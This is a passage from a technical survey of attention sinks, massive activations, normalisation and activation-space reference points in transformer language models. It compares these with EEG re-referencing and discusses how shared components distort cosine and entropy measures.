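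Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the quadratic formula's assumption that SiLU barely changes its input on the tokens in question. They checked six models and found this roughly true only in Llama 2 7B. In QwQ-32B, the cosine between SiLU's input and output was 0.30, but the assumption requires a value close to 1.

They propose that one coordinate of the MLP's input, coordinate 894 in Llama-3.2-1B, works as a switch for massive activations. In their main example, this coordinate is 8.8 on the first token, while every other coordinate is below 2 in absolute value, and the massive activations that follow reach about 400. They also fed the MLP random vectors. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest value into coordinate 894, but not when they moved it into coordinate 0 or 1742.

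The two explanations are more similar than they sound. Mao and colleagues prove that the output grows with the square of the switch coordinate once that coordinate is large, so both groups describe a quadratic amplifier. The direction s could also lie mostly along one coordinate. Two different methods provide some independent confirmation of the weights involved. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the massive activations of Llama 2 7B to unit 7890 inside the second layer's MLP, and Mao and colleagues list the same unit as one of two that dominate the output.

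*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the amplification to the RMSNorm weights as well as the MLP, and argues that it happens in one layer per model. The one-layer claim is nearly right, but Sun and colleagues list two amplifying MLPs for Qwen2.5 7B, in layers 4 and 5.

### Why the first token?

Sun and colleagues put each token in a model's vocabulary at the start of a sequence and checked for massive activations. In seven models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of tokens developed them. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions, so a token's meaning has little effect on whether it develops them.

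Language models of this type let a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens, so it can attend only to itself, and the attention step returns its own value vector (the vector that a head passes on from a token). For every later token, the step returns a weighted average of its own value vector and those of earlier tokens.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, work out what averaging does. They assume that every value vector has length 1 and consists of a shared part of length α and an individual part in a random direction. If a token attends to the others with weights p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected squared length of the average is

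α² + (1 − α²)(p₁² + p₂² + …)

For the first token, the only weight is 1, so the result is 1. A token that spreads its attention evenly over 64 tokens gets α² + (1 − α²)/64, which is only slightly more than the shared part, α². In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the length of the attention output falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at position 64. Averaging has the same effect here, inside the model, as it had on similarities between cluster centres. The first token keeps its individual part because it has no earlier tokens to be averaged with.

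Li and colleagues tested the idea in Llama 2 7B. When they stopped token 10 from attending to anything before it, token 10 became a sink. They also left the attention pattern alone and changed the token's attention output o directly, in two ways:

- μ + λ(o − μ), where μ is the mean value vector for that layer, enlarges the token's departure from the mean. With a large enough λ, this produced a sink.
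- λo enlarges the whole vector, measured from zero. This produced no sink.

They included the second version to rule out length alone as the cause. The result also depends on the reference point, since enlarging the vector from the mean makes the token a sink but enlarging it from zero does not. The second vector equals the first plus (λ − 1)μ, so both contain the same enlarged individual part and differ only in that the second contains more of the mean.

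In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) repeated the attention experiment on five models and measured the share of heads that give a token more than 30% of the attention on average. When they forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself, this share rose from almost nothing to 84% in Llama 2 7B, 74% in Llama-3.2-3B, 51% in Qwen2-7B and 47% in Pythia-1B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. Massive activations also appeared on the token. Changing the position number that the model encodes in the first token's key had little effect, never lowering the share by more than three percentage points.

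Another experiment used texts that repeat a single token. All the value vectors in such a text are the same, so averaging them changes nothing. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position. Once a different token entered the text, they disappeared from the positions after it. The effect was weaker and less regular in Mistral and Pythia.

Full stops and line breaks can have massive activations too. According to Sun and colleagues, these tokens attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they behave much as if nothing came before them.

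### Position or BOS token?

Attention sinks depend on both the first position and the BOS token, in proportions that vary by model. The two usually coincide because many models start every sequence with a BOS token, so Kiya and colleagues separated them by moving the token to position 16. In Llama 2 7B, 92% of heads still had a sink at the first position, and 76% now had one at position 16 too. In Mistral, the share of heads with a sink at the first position fell from 98% to 17%, and 64% had one at position 16.

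Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of heads with a sink on the first token fell only from 93.7% to 89.4%, and almost all of the drop was in the first two layers. In Mistral, the share fell from 87.5% to 1.9%. They think this is because Mistral used a sliding window in training, so later tokens couldn't attend to the start of the text, but they don't test this explanation.

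A model can learn a sink without ever seeing a BOS token, although it may take longer. Peng and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters. After 20 billion tokens of text, 36% of heads had a sink in the model trained with a BOS token, compared with 10% in the model trained without one. After 100 billion tokens, the shares were 77% and 80%. Leaving out the BOS token therefore won't remove sinks or massive activations in every model. It would work for Mistral but do very little for Llama.

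### From massive activation to attention sink

Suppose a token's activation has 4,096 coordinates, where two are 1,000 and 500 and the rest are about 1 in size. Its length is about 1,120. RMSNorm, leaving out the learned weights, rescales that length to √4,096 = 64, which turns the two large coordinates into 57 and 29 and the others into about 0.06. In an ordinary token, where all the coordinates are about 1 in size, they stay about 1. RMSNorm therefore reduces the massive activations to a moderate size, but it also shrinks the rest of the token's activation, including anything specific to the text, by a factor of about 17.

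If a second token had the same two large values but unrelated content elsewhere, its cosine with the first would be about 0.997. Sun and colleagues observed this kind of similarity in Llama 2 7B, where tokens that differed before the MLP of layer 2 pointed in almost the same direction after it. Rescaling doesn't change a cosine, so the similarity already exists in the residual stream before RMSNorm. RMSNorm makes the vector usable by bringing it into the range that the next block normally receives.

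An attention head computes a token's key from this rescaled vector. Because only a few of the vector's coordinates matter, the key is nearly the same in every text. Sun and colleagues report that the keys of such tokens usually vary in only one or two of a typical head's 128 dimensions. During training, a head can learn queries that point towards this key. Its dot product with the query is then much higher than that of any other key, and the softmax (the function that turns scores into attention weights) exaggerates the gap. If one token scores 6 higher than 63 others with equal scores, it gets 86% of the attention. Other heads learn queries closer to the ordinary keys, and they have no sink.

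Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still attend to something. Sink tokens, which receive this attention, usually have very short value vectors, so attending to them adds little to the head's output. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise does almost nothing, because it attends to the BOS token.

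### Do massive activations cause sinks?

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still describes massive activations as causing attention sinks through the key vectors. The most direct evidence comes from interventions on trained models. Mao and colleagues set coordinate 894 to a strongly negative value on the first token of ten sentences. The massive activations disappeared, and the first token's average share of attention in the next layer dropped from 0.89 to about 0.46.

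The remaining 0.46 is hard to interpret because the average includes the first token's attention to itself, which is always 1, and early tokens have few others to attend to. In a ten-token sentence with evenly spread attention, the first token would still receive 0.29 on average. The intervention clearly weakens the sink, but how much of it survives depends on sentence length.

The answer also depends on the architecture. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. Based on a test that held three massive coordinates at zero or at their median, on only eight sequences, the paper concludes that Llama-3-8B routes its sink through these few coordinates. GPT-2 and Pythia, which use an older form of normalisation, produce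 their sinks elsewhere.

To study this question, Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens, then repeated the training with one change at a time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Change | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
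| The same, but with input RMSNorm only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| A squashing function on each coordinate instead of RMSNorm | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Attention gates that depend on the current activation | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Training loss only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

With altered normalisation, massive activations shrink by a factor of 7 to 40 but the sinks remain. The model with the squashing function still used the first token as its sink, by some other means. In the last row, massive activations grow tenfold and most sinks disappear. That result is less certain, because Sun and colleagues measure sinks over 64 positions and this model never had to predict anything at the start of a text. The gated MLP isn't essential, since models with a simpler MLP or with only attention blocks also developed massive activations and sinks.

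*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* also challenges the view that massive activations are the main cause. It argues that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations keep the sink token's content from mixing with the rest. In its experiments, suppressing massive activations and deleting the sink token's value vector together brought the sinks back. This suggests that a sink needs a token that contributes almost nothing, and that massive activations are one way to produce such a token.

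### Or do sinks cause massive activations?

Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose the reverse causal direction. Their explanation is based on training, when an algorithm works backwards from the prediction error to compute a gradient for each vector, which measures how the error would change if the vector changed. The gradient for a token's value vector is the sum of the gradients of all the tokens that attend to it, weighted by attention. If 63 later tokens each give the first token 0.8 of their attention, the weights add up to about 50, compared with about 0.6 for a token that gets 0.01 from each. A sink therefore receives far more gradient than other tokens.

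During backpropagation, RMSNorm shrinks a gradient in proportion to the length of the vector it rescaled. A longer activation on the first token therefore weakens the excess gradient, and Chen and Yao argue that this is why massive activations grow during training.

To test this, they multiplied each value vector by r/(r + C), where r is its squared length and C is a learned constant. This barely changes long value vectors but shrinks short ones, along with most of the gradient passing through them. Sink tokens have short value vectors, so the change mainly affects them. In models with 100 million and 300 million parameters, the sinks remained and the first token's activations became clearly smaller.

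The result fits both their explanation and the one about mixing. Their change also brings the sink token's value vector closer to zero in the forward computation, which is much like deleting it. If massive activations exist to keep the sink token's content out of the mix, this change would make them less necessary, regardless of its effect on the gradients.

The role of weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, is also unresolved. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes the growth of massive activations to weight decay, but when Sun and colleagues trained without it, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275.

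Much of the disagreement comes from using "cause" in two senses. In a trained Llama model, heads have learned to rely on the key that massive activations produce, so removing the massive activations weakens the sink. A model trained without massive activations can learn to make sinks in another way. Chen and Yao's claim is about why training produces massive activations, which is compatible with both findings. The evidence rules out the general claim that sinks require massive activations, but it doesn't show why ordinary training produces the two together.

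### Sinks that start in the middle

The sinks described so far form in the early layers and last through most of the model. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found others that form later. They had models write long solutions to mathematics problems and looked for tokens that drew unusual attention. In DeepSeek-14B, the tokens at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530 of one text looked ordinary up to layer 22. That layer's MLP then turned their activations towards the BOS token's and made them far longer than those of normal tokens.

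These secondary sinks last between 2 and 22 layers. The longer the vector that the MLP produces, the stronger the sink and the more layers it lasts. Secondary sinks usually fall on tokens with little meaning. They appear at about the depth where the BOS token's sink is weakest, so they may compensate for that weakness. Wong and colleagues tested 11 model families on the same kind of text and found secondary sinks in several Qwen families and models derived from them, but not in others, such as Llama-3.1 and Phi-4. The sinks are more prominent in models with extra training on mathematics.

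When comparing models, Wong and colleagues counted a token as a secondary sink if its activation had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the BOS token's activation. This method finds only sinks that point in nearly the same direction as the BOS token's activation, so a model with a count of zero might still have secondary sinks that point in other directions.

Secondary sinks are a practical problem for anyone who computes a mean vector. Leaving out the first token removes most massive activations in a short text. But in a long piece of reasoning by a Qwen model, activations with nearly the same direction can appear thousands of tokens later. They can also appear in only some layers, so the mean can include them at layer 25 but not at layer 20.

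## Does a network have a natural zero?

EEG researchers have no neutral place to put a reference electrode. A network's activations do have a zero vector, but it may be no more meaningful than a voltage of zero at the mastoid. We can check each step of the network by adding a constant to its input and seeing whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the zero of that input is arbitrary. In a transformer, the output changes for some steps but not for others.

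### Softmax and the common level

A language model ends with an output matrix that turns the final activation into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Adding k to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(k), which cancels. A logit of 12 therefore means nothing on its own, like the voltage at one electrode. The difference between two logits is meaningful because it is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A layer that adds 5 to the logit for "Paris" doesn't make "Paris" more likely if it also adds 5 to every other logit.

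We can remove the common level by subtracting the average logit from each logit. With V tokens in the vocabulary, this is the same as multiplying the logits by the matrix I − 11ᵀ/V. It is the average reference, with tokens in place of electrodes. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) uses this matrix to discard the one direction that is "invisible to the softmax".

Attention heads apply softmax to the dot products of a query q with the keys. Adding the same vector c to every key (after any position encoding) adds q·c to all of that query's scores, so the attention weights don't change. Adding c to every query does change them, because it adds c·k to the score of key k, which differs from key to key. A component that all queries share can therefore make every token attend more to the same key.

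In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) use this freedom to compress models. They subtract t times the average row from every row of the output matrix, which shifts all the logits for a given activation by the same amount, so at full precision the predictions are the same for any t. But the choice of t mattered a lot when they rounded the weights to 4 bits. With simple rounding, the compressed Phi-4-mini's divergence from the original predictions was 1.23 without a shift, 0.81 at t = 1 (ordinary mean subtraction) and 0.35 at t = 4, so subtracting the mean wasn't the best choice. Rounding depends on the size of the weights, so a shift that has no effect on the full-precision predictions can still change those of the compressed model.

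The common level of the logits sometimes matters. Gemma 4 passes each logit through a squashing function before softmax, so Kadav and colleagues had to restore the common level first. Some training recipes also include a "z-loss", a penalty that keeps this level from drifting. According to *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026), centering the output matrix changes this penalty but not the predictions.

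### LayerNorm is an average reference

GPT-2, Pythia and other older models normalise activations with LayerNorm. It subtracts the mean of a vector's own coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned weight and offset to each coordinate. For a vector with d coordinates, the subtraction is

x − 1(1ᵀx)/d = (I − 11ᵀ/d)x

LayerNorm's mean subtraction is the same operation as the average reference, with coordinates in place of electrodes. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) describe it geometrically in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*. Subtracting the mean removes the component of x along the all-ones vector, and dividing by the standard deviation then scales the remainder to length √d.

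In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) checked how much mean subtraction has to remove. They ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and measured the angle between each activation and the all-ones vector. In six models the average angle was between 88.7 and 90.0 degrees, so the activations had almost no component in that direction. In GPT-2 XL it was 101.5 degrees. The cosine of that angle is about −0.2, so the all-ones direction accounts for about 4% of a typical activation's squared length.

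In GPT-2 XL every layer receives its input through LayerNorm, so that 4% can't affect anything the model does. Cosines computed from raw activations still include it. This is a rare case in which the architecture justifies a subtraction.

The all-ones direction has a physical meaning in EEG, because a change at the reference electrode moves every channel by the same amount. In a network it is one direction among thousands, and two random directions in such a large space are almost perpendicular. The angles in the other six models are therefore what we would expect if the all-ones vector had no special role.

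### Projecting out a direction

Let u be the all-ones vector divided by its length. The average reference then becomes

x − (x·u)u

Replacing u with any other vector of length 1 gives the operation that interpretability researchers call projecting out a direction. Removing a "formality" direction from every activation does to that direction what LayerNorm does to the all-ones direction. As in EEG, one dimension is lost. Two activations that differed only in that dimension become identical, and no later processing can separate them.

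The single-electrode references also have a counterpart in networks. Subtracting along a direction u has the general form x − (f·x)u, where f is any vector with f·u = 1. Like the electrode weights, f determines how much to subtract. Ordinary projection uses f = u.

### RMSNorm measures from zero

RMSNorm, which most current models use instead, subtracts nothing before it rescales. Leaving out the learned weights,

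RMSNorm(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖

Doubling x doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the output stays the same. Adding a constant to every coordinate changes the direction of x from zero, so the output changes too. The table shows the three steps applied to (5, 3, 1), to the same vector with 10 added to each coordinate, and to (5, 3, 1) doubled.

| Step | (5, 3, 1) | (15, 13, 11) | (10, 6, 2) |
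|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | (0.87, 0.12, 0.02) | (0.87, 0.12, 0.02) | (0.98, 0.02, 0.00) |
| LayerNorm | (1.22, 0, −1.22) | (1.22, 0, −1.22) | (1.22, 0, −1.22) |
| RMSNorm | (1.46, 0.88, 0.29) | (1.14, 0.99, 0.84) | (1.46, 0.88, 0.29) |

*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that RMSNorm's outputs lie on an ellipsoid centred at the origin. LayerNorm also divides by a length, so it depends on where zero is, except along the all-ones direction.

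Subtracting a mean from stored activations affects only the analysis, but doing so inside a running model can change what the next layer receives. For example, RMSNorm turns the activation (10, 1) into (1.41, 0.14). If a researcher subtracts the mean (10, 0) before this step and doesn't add it back, the next layer receives (0, 1.41) instead.

Unlike the scalp, a network has a computational zero, and we know exactly where it is. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) show how far a model's behaviour determines its location. If two models give identical logits on every input and neither has an output bias, then under mild conditions an invertible linear map turns one model's final activations into the other's, which leaves zero in place. If there is a bias, a model can shift all its final activations by a fixed vector and adjust the bias to compensate, so the zero can move.

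Angles between activations are more arbitrary than the zero. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that if a linear layer follows, we can multiply the activations by any invertible matrix and adjust that layer's weights to cancel the change. The network computes the same function, but the cosines between its activations may be very different.

### Two kinds of mean

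When interpretability researchers say they centered their activations, they usually mean they subtracted an average over inputs. LayerNorm instead subtracts an average over coordinates. Suppose a model's activations have three coordinates, and we record two activations, A and B.

| | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | (5, 3, 1) | (7, 3, 5) | (−2, 0, −4) |
| Minus the mean over coordinates | (2, 0, −2) | (2, −2, 0) | (0, 2, −2) |
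| Minus the mean over inputs | (−1, 0, −2) | (1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, −4) |

The mean over coordinates is a separate number for each activation (3 for A and 5 for B). Subtracting it changes the difference between A and B and removes a dimension, which changes the covariance. The mean over inputs is a single vector, (6, 3, 3), so subtracting it from both activations changes neither their difference nor the covariance.

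Only subtracting the mean over coordinates corresponds to re-referencing. Subtracting the mean over inputs is closer to baseline correction, another EEG step, in which researchers subtract from each electrode its own average voltage during a quiet period, usually just before the stimulus. The argument about the average reference therefore doesn't directly apply to whether to subtract a mean activation. It is more relevant to projecting out a direction, which does remove information.

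Gupta and colleagues make a related point about batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean over inputs from the activations inside a network. The network can undo this with a learned offset, because batch normalisation subtracts the same vector for every input. A learned offset can't undo LayerNorm's subtraction, because LayerNorm subtracts a different amount from each activation.

### What does the zero stand for?

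The zero vector has a definite meaning at the output matrix. If there is no bias, a final activation of zero makes every logit zero, so softmax gives every token the same probability. In Llama 3 8B, which has 128,256 tokens, each would get about 0.0008%. That is far from a neutral prediction about English text, where "the" is much more common than most other tokens.

For a concept in the middle of the network, it is even less clear that zero means "absent". Let d be a unit vector that points from casual to formal writing. If we measure from the zero vector, the formality of an activation x is x·d. Suppose casual texts average 7 and formal ones average 12. A casual text then seems to contain 7 units of formality, but the 7 is mostly due to activations in general lying some way from zero in this direction.

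We can measure from another point, v₀. Write x as v₀ plus the displacement x − v₀, and split the displacement into a part along d and a part r perpendicular to it:

x = v₀ + r + αd, where α = (x − v₀)·d = x·d − v₀·d

The strength α is now an affine function of x, meaning a linear function plus a constant. To remove the concept, we set α to zero:

x − αd = x − (x·d)d + (v₀·d)d

This is ordinary projection followed by adding back a fixed amount of d. Only the component of v₀ along d matters. For an email that scores 10 on the raw scale, with equal numbers of casual and formal texts in the data, the choices give:

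| v₀ | Formality of the email | Raw score of every text after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 10 | 0 |
| Average casual text | 3 | 7 |
| Average of all texts | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Average formal text | −2 | 12 |

Each of the four removals gives every text the same score along d, so all four erase the distinction equally well. But that score differs between removals. A raw score of 0 is further from the casual average than the formal average is, and the model may never have processed an activation like that. The removal in the second row makes every text casual and the one in the third makes every text average, so "removing formality" could describe either. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that it is unjustified to assume a concept is absent at zero, because typical activations are often far from the origin and most behaviours are usually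 present to some degree.

One advantage of measuring from the overall mean is that removal then changes the activations least. Removal moves each activation by (x − v₀)·d, and the average square of this distance is smallest when v₀·d equals the mean of x·d. If every text sat at its group's average, the mean squared change would be 96.5 with the zero vector and 6.25 with the overall mean. LEACE, a concept-erasure method that Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this kind of calculation to find the affine edit that stops every linear classifier from detecting a concept while changing the activations as little as possible on average. The edit leaves the mean where it was, and it may subtract along a slant, as the single-electrode references do, to allow for correlations between coordinates.

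The MLPs in Llama models have no bias terms, but training can still put a unit's threshold wherever it is useful. A unit with weights w switches on at around w·h = 0, where h is the normalised activation. As with SAE features, a component m that every h contains adds a constant, w·m, to the unit's input, and training can adjust this constant just like a bias. The lack of bias terms therefore doesn't make zero a guide to where a concept begins.

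### Positions and displacements

If concepts have their own starting points, a network may have many of them. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides activation space into up to 32,000 regions. Each region has a centre and ten directions of variation around it, so the method is an affine decomposition with a different v₀ in each region.

Some information depends on which region an activation is in, and some on its position within that region. In tests on Gemma-2-2B, Shafran and colleagues looked for the parts of an activation that control particular answers. Using only the centres of the regions worked as well as the full method for facts about a city, such as its continent. But for tracking which option in a multiple-choice question is correct, using only the centres lowered the score from 80% to 39%.

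They also used the centres for steering, which means changing activations while the model runs in order to change its output. A centre μ can serve as a position to move towards or as a displacement to add:

- moving towards it: (1 − α)x + αμ
- adding it: x + αμ

The model continued the prompt "I think that", and another language model scored how well the text matched the intended concept and how fluent it was. On 100 regions of Gemma-2-2B, moving towards the centre scored 0.24 on average and adding it scored 0.124. For 100 SAE features, adding the direction averaged 0.195 and moving towards it averaged 0.177. Individual scores varied by about 0.2 around these averages, so with 100 items the difference for the centres is clear, but the difference for the SAE directions could easily be chance.

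Shafran and colleagues conclude that the centres mainly encode absolute positions. This fits the affine picture, but the algebra makes the result harder to interpret, because

(1 − α)x + αμ = (1 − α)[x + (α/(1 − α))μ]

Adding μ with strength α/(1 − α) gives the expression in brackets. At matching strengths, the two methods therefore produce vectors that point in the same direction and differ only in length. Gemma 2 uses RMSNorm, so the next layer receives the same input either way. But adding a centre makes the activation longer than usual, so updates from later layers have less effect on it. The gap between 0.24 and 0.124 may come from this effect or from the particular strengths that Shafran and colleagues tried, so it is weak evidence that a centre is a position rather than a displacement.

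### Do attention sinks supply a reference frame?

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, propose that the model builds its own reference point. In their view, attention sinks are anchors that let tokens establish their positions relative to one another, and without them directions in activation space would have no stable meaning. They distinguish three types of frame:

- Centralised, in Llama, Mistral and Gemma: the BOS token gets 30 to 40% of the attention.
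- Distributed, in Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2: several tokens get 10 to 15% each.
- Bidirectional, in BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which process text in both directions: the tokens at both ends serve as anchors.

The types are less distinct than their names suggest. Ruscio and colleagues counted an average of 1.00 significant reference tokens in Llama-3.2-3B, 1.23 in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.60 in XLM-RoBERTa.

They attribute the centralised type to rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. They argue that the first token, at position 0, has an advantage because it isn't rotated. But the rotations affect the dot product of a query and a key only through the difference between their angles. Numbering the positions from 100 instead of 0 would leave every attention score unchanged, so position 0 is as arbitrary as an EEG reference. Consistent with this,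 Kiya and colleagues found that changing the first token's position number hardly affected the sinks.

Ruscio and colleagues also claim that softmax makes reference frames mathematically necessary, because attention weights must sum to one. Their evidence comes from measurements, mostly of the shape of attention patterns, on models that others had trained. They found that sinks appear very early in training, but this is also compatible with other explanations.

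Training models differently is a stronger test. Sun and colleagues trained a model with gates that depend on the current activation. It still used softmax, but it lost most of its sinks and predicted text just as well. Fixed gates and gates that depended only on position had little effect, leaving sinks in 42.2% and 41.1% of heads respectively. Most of the sinks disappeared when heads had another way to switch off their output in response to the text, which suggests that this is what sinks are mainly for. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, a 2026 study of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, provides weaker support. It found that interfering with the sinks did not reduce image quality.

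The gates may take over the role of the reference frame, but anyone who argues this can no longer claim that softmax makes sinks necessary.

A more modest version of the proposal does hold. Since softmax depends only on differences, we can subtract the sink's score s from every score in a head. The weight on another token j is then

exp(sⱼ − s) / (1 + the sum of exp(sₖ − s) over all tokens k other than the sink)

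Suppose two ordinary tokens score 2 and 1. Without a sink, they get 73% and 27% of the attention, even if neither is relevant. With a sink that scores 5, they get about 5% and 2%, and the sink gets the rest. A token has to score above 5 to get more attention than the sink. The sink's score therefore serves as a reference level for the other tokens' scores, like the voltage at a reference electrode.

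This reference applies to the scores within one head, and other heads can have different levels. It doesn't provide an origin for the activations. When a head attends mostly to the sink, its output is close to the ordinary zero vector.

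## How much do measures of similarity and dimension depend on the shared component?

Researchers noticed unusually high cosine similarities between language model activations years before they traced the cause to particular coordinates and tokens. The shared components behind these similarities also distort measures of how many dimensions a layer uses and how closely two networks resemble each other. Subtracting the mean removes the distortion only in some cases.

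### Nearly parallel words

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, drew random words from different sentences and averaged the cosines between their activations. If activations pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be about 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Seen from the zero vector, the activations lie in a narrow cone, a property researchers call anisotropy. Ethayarajh suggested that it might be inherent to how models adapt a word's vector to its context.

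A high baseline makes individual cosines hard to interpret. Suppose the same word in different sentences has an average cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, the model hardly adapts the word to its context, but if they average 0.99, occurrences of the same word are less alike than random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-word average from each score. After this correction, occurrences of the same word in GPT-2's last layer were hardly more alike than random words, which suggested that word vectors in this layer are almost entirely context-specific.

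Unlike moving the reference point, correcting the score lowers every cosine in a layer by the same amount. The ranking of pairs therefore stays the same, and any coordinate that dominated the cosines before the correction still dominates them.

### Rogue dimensions

A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cos(u, v) = u₁v₁/(‖u‖‖v‖) + u₂v₂/(‖u‖‖v‖) + …

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged each coordinate's term in the cosine over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The models they tested have 768 coordinates, so if all coordinates contributed equally to the cone, each would supply about 0.13% of the average cosine.

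| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the three largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Timkey and van Schijndel called these coordinates rogue dimensions. One of them averages 180 in XLNet's last layer, while the other coordinates average −0.08. After they removed the five largest contributors in each layer, no layer of any model had an average cosine above 0.25. Occurrences of the same word were clearly more alike than random words at every depth, so much of the extreme context-specificity that Ethayarajh had found in GPT-2 came from a few coordinates.

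A coordinate that has the same large value on every token raises all the cosines, but the other coordinates still determine which pairs are most similar. A coordinate that varies a lot can determine the ranking itself. To tell these cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel correlated the cosines before and after removing the top coordinates. In BERT's layer 11 and GPT-2's last layer, similarity mostly depended on one to three coordinates. BERT's cosines without the top coordinate accounted for only 5% of the variation in the original ones. GPT-2's accounted for 82% without the top coordinate and 23% without the top three.

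They then tried standardising, which subtracts the mean μ from each coordinate and divides by the coordinate's standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ)/σ

Standardising made the cosines agree better with people's similarity ratings for 4,577 pairs of words, in every model and layer except the early layers of BERT. With raw cosines, the last layers had seemed to lose information about word meaning, but after standardising they matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. Subtracting the mean without rescaling also helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates vary so much that they still dominate the cosines after centering. No choice of reference point can fix this, because the problem is the scale of those coordinates.

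The agreement with people is better evidence than a low average cosine would be, because centering can produce a low average cosine regardless of what the vectors encode, as follows from Abrahao's identity.

### One long vector and the entropy of a layer

Other measures describe a whole layer by the number of directions its activations use. Stack the activations of a text as the rows of a matrix X, one row per token. Find the direction along which the squared projections of the rows have the largest sum, and call that sum σ₁². Then find the best direction perpendicular to it, with sum σ₂², and so on. Together these sums equal the total squared length of all the rows, so dividing each by the total gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. The matrix-based entropy is

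H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

It is 0 if all the activations lie on one line through the zero vector and log k if they spread evenly over k directions. The formula doesn't subtract a mean, so the reference point is the zero vector.

In many models this entropy drops sharply after the early layers and recovers later, a pattern known as a compression valley. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) finds the valley in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, followed by peaks at about layers 27 and 28. *Layer by Layer* (2025) interprets the valley as an information bottleneck, in which the model keeps what matters about the text and discards the rest.

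Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that a single massive activation is enough to produce one. Let M be the squared length of the BOS token's row and R the sum of the squared lengths of the other rows. Let α be the fraction of R that lies along the BOS token's direction. Then

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The proof is short. σ₁² is the largest sum that any direction can have, and the BOS token's own direction already has the sum M + αR. The top direction's share of the total is therefore at least

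p = (M + αR)/(M + R)

If the rows use r directions in all, the entropy is highest when the remainder, 1 − p, spreads evenly over the other r − 1. This gives an upper limit:

H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

Suppose a layer has 99 tokens whose activations have length 10 and are perpendicular to one another, so that R = 9,900. Adding a BOS token whose activation has length 1,000 and is perpendicular to the rest gives M = 1,000,000 and α = 0. Then p = 1,000,000/1,009,900, or 99.0%, and the entropy is at most 0.010 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Without the BOS row, the entropy is log 99, about 4.6 nats. The BOS row makes the layer appear almost one-dimensional, even though the other 99 activations are as spread out as possible.

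Subtracting the mean doesn't help here, because the BOS token moves only from 1,000 to 990 and its direction still holds 99.0% of the variance. It works when the tokens share an offset. Suppose that no token is extreme, but each of the 100 activations is the sum of the same vector of length 100 and its own part of length 10, which is perpendicular to the shared vector and to the other parts. The entropy is again 0.10 nats, but subtracting the mean raises it to 4.6.

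| What the tokens share | Entropy of all 100 tokens | First token left out | Mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
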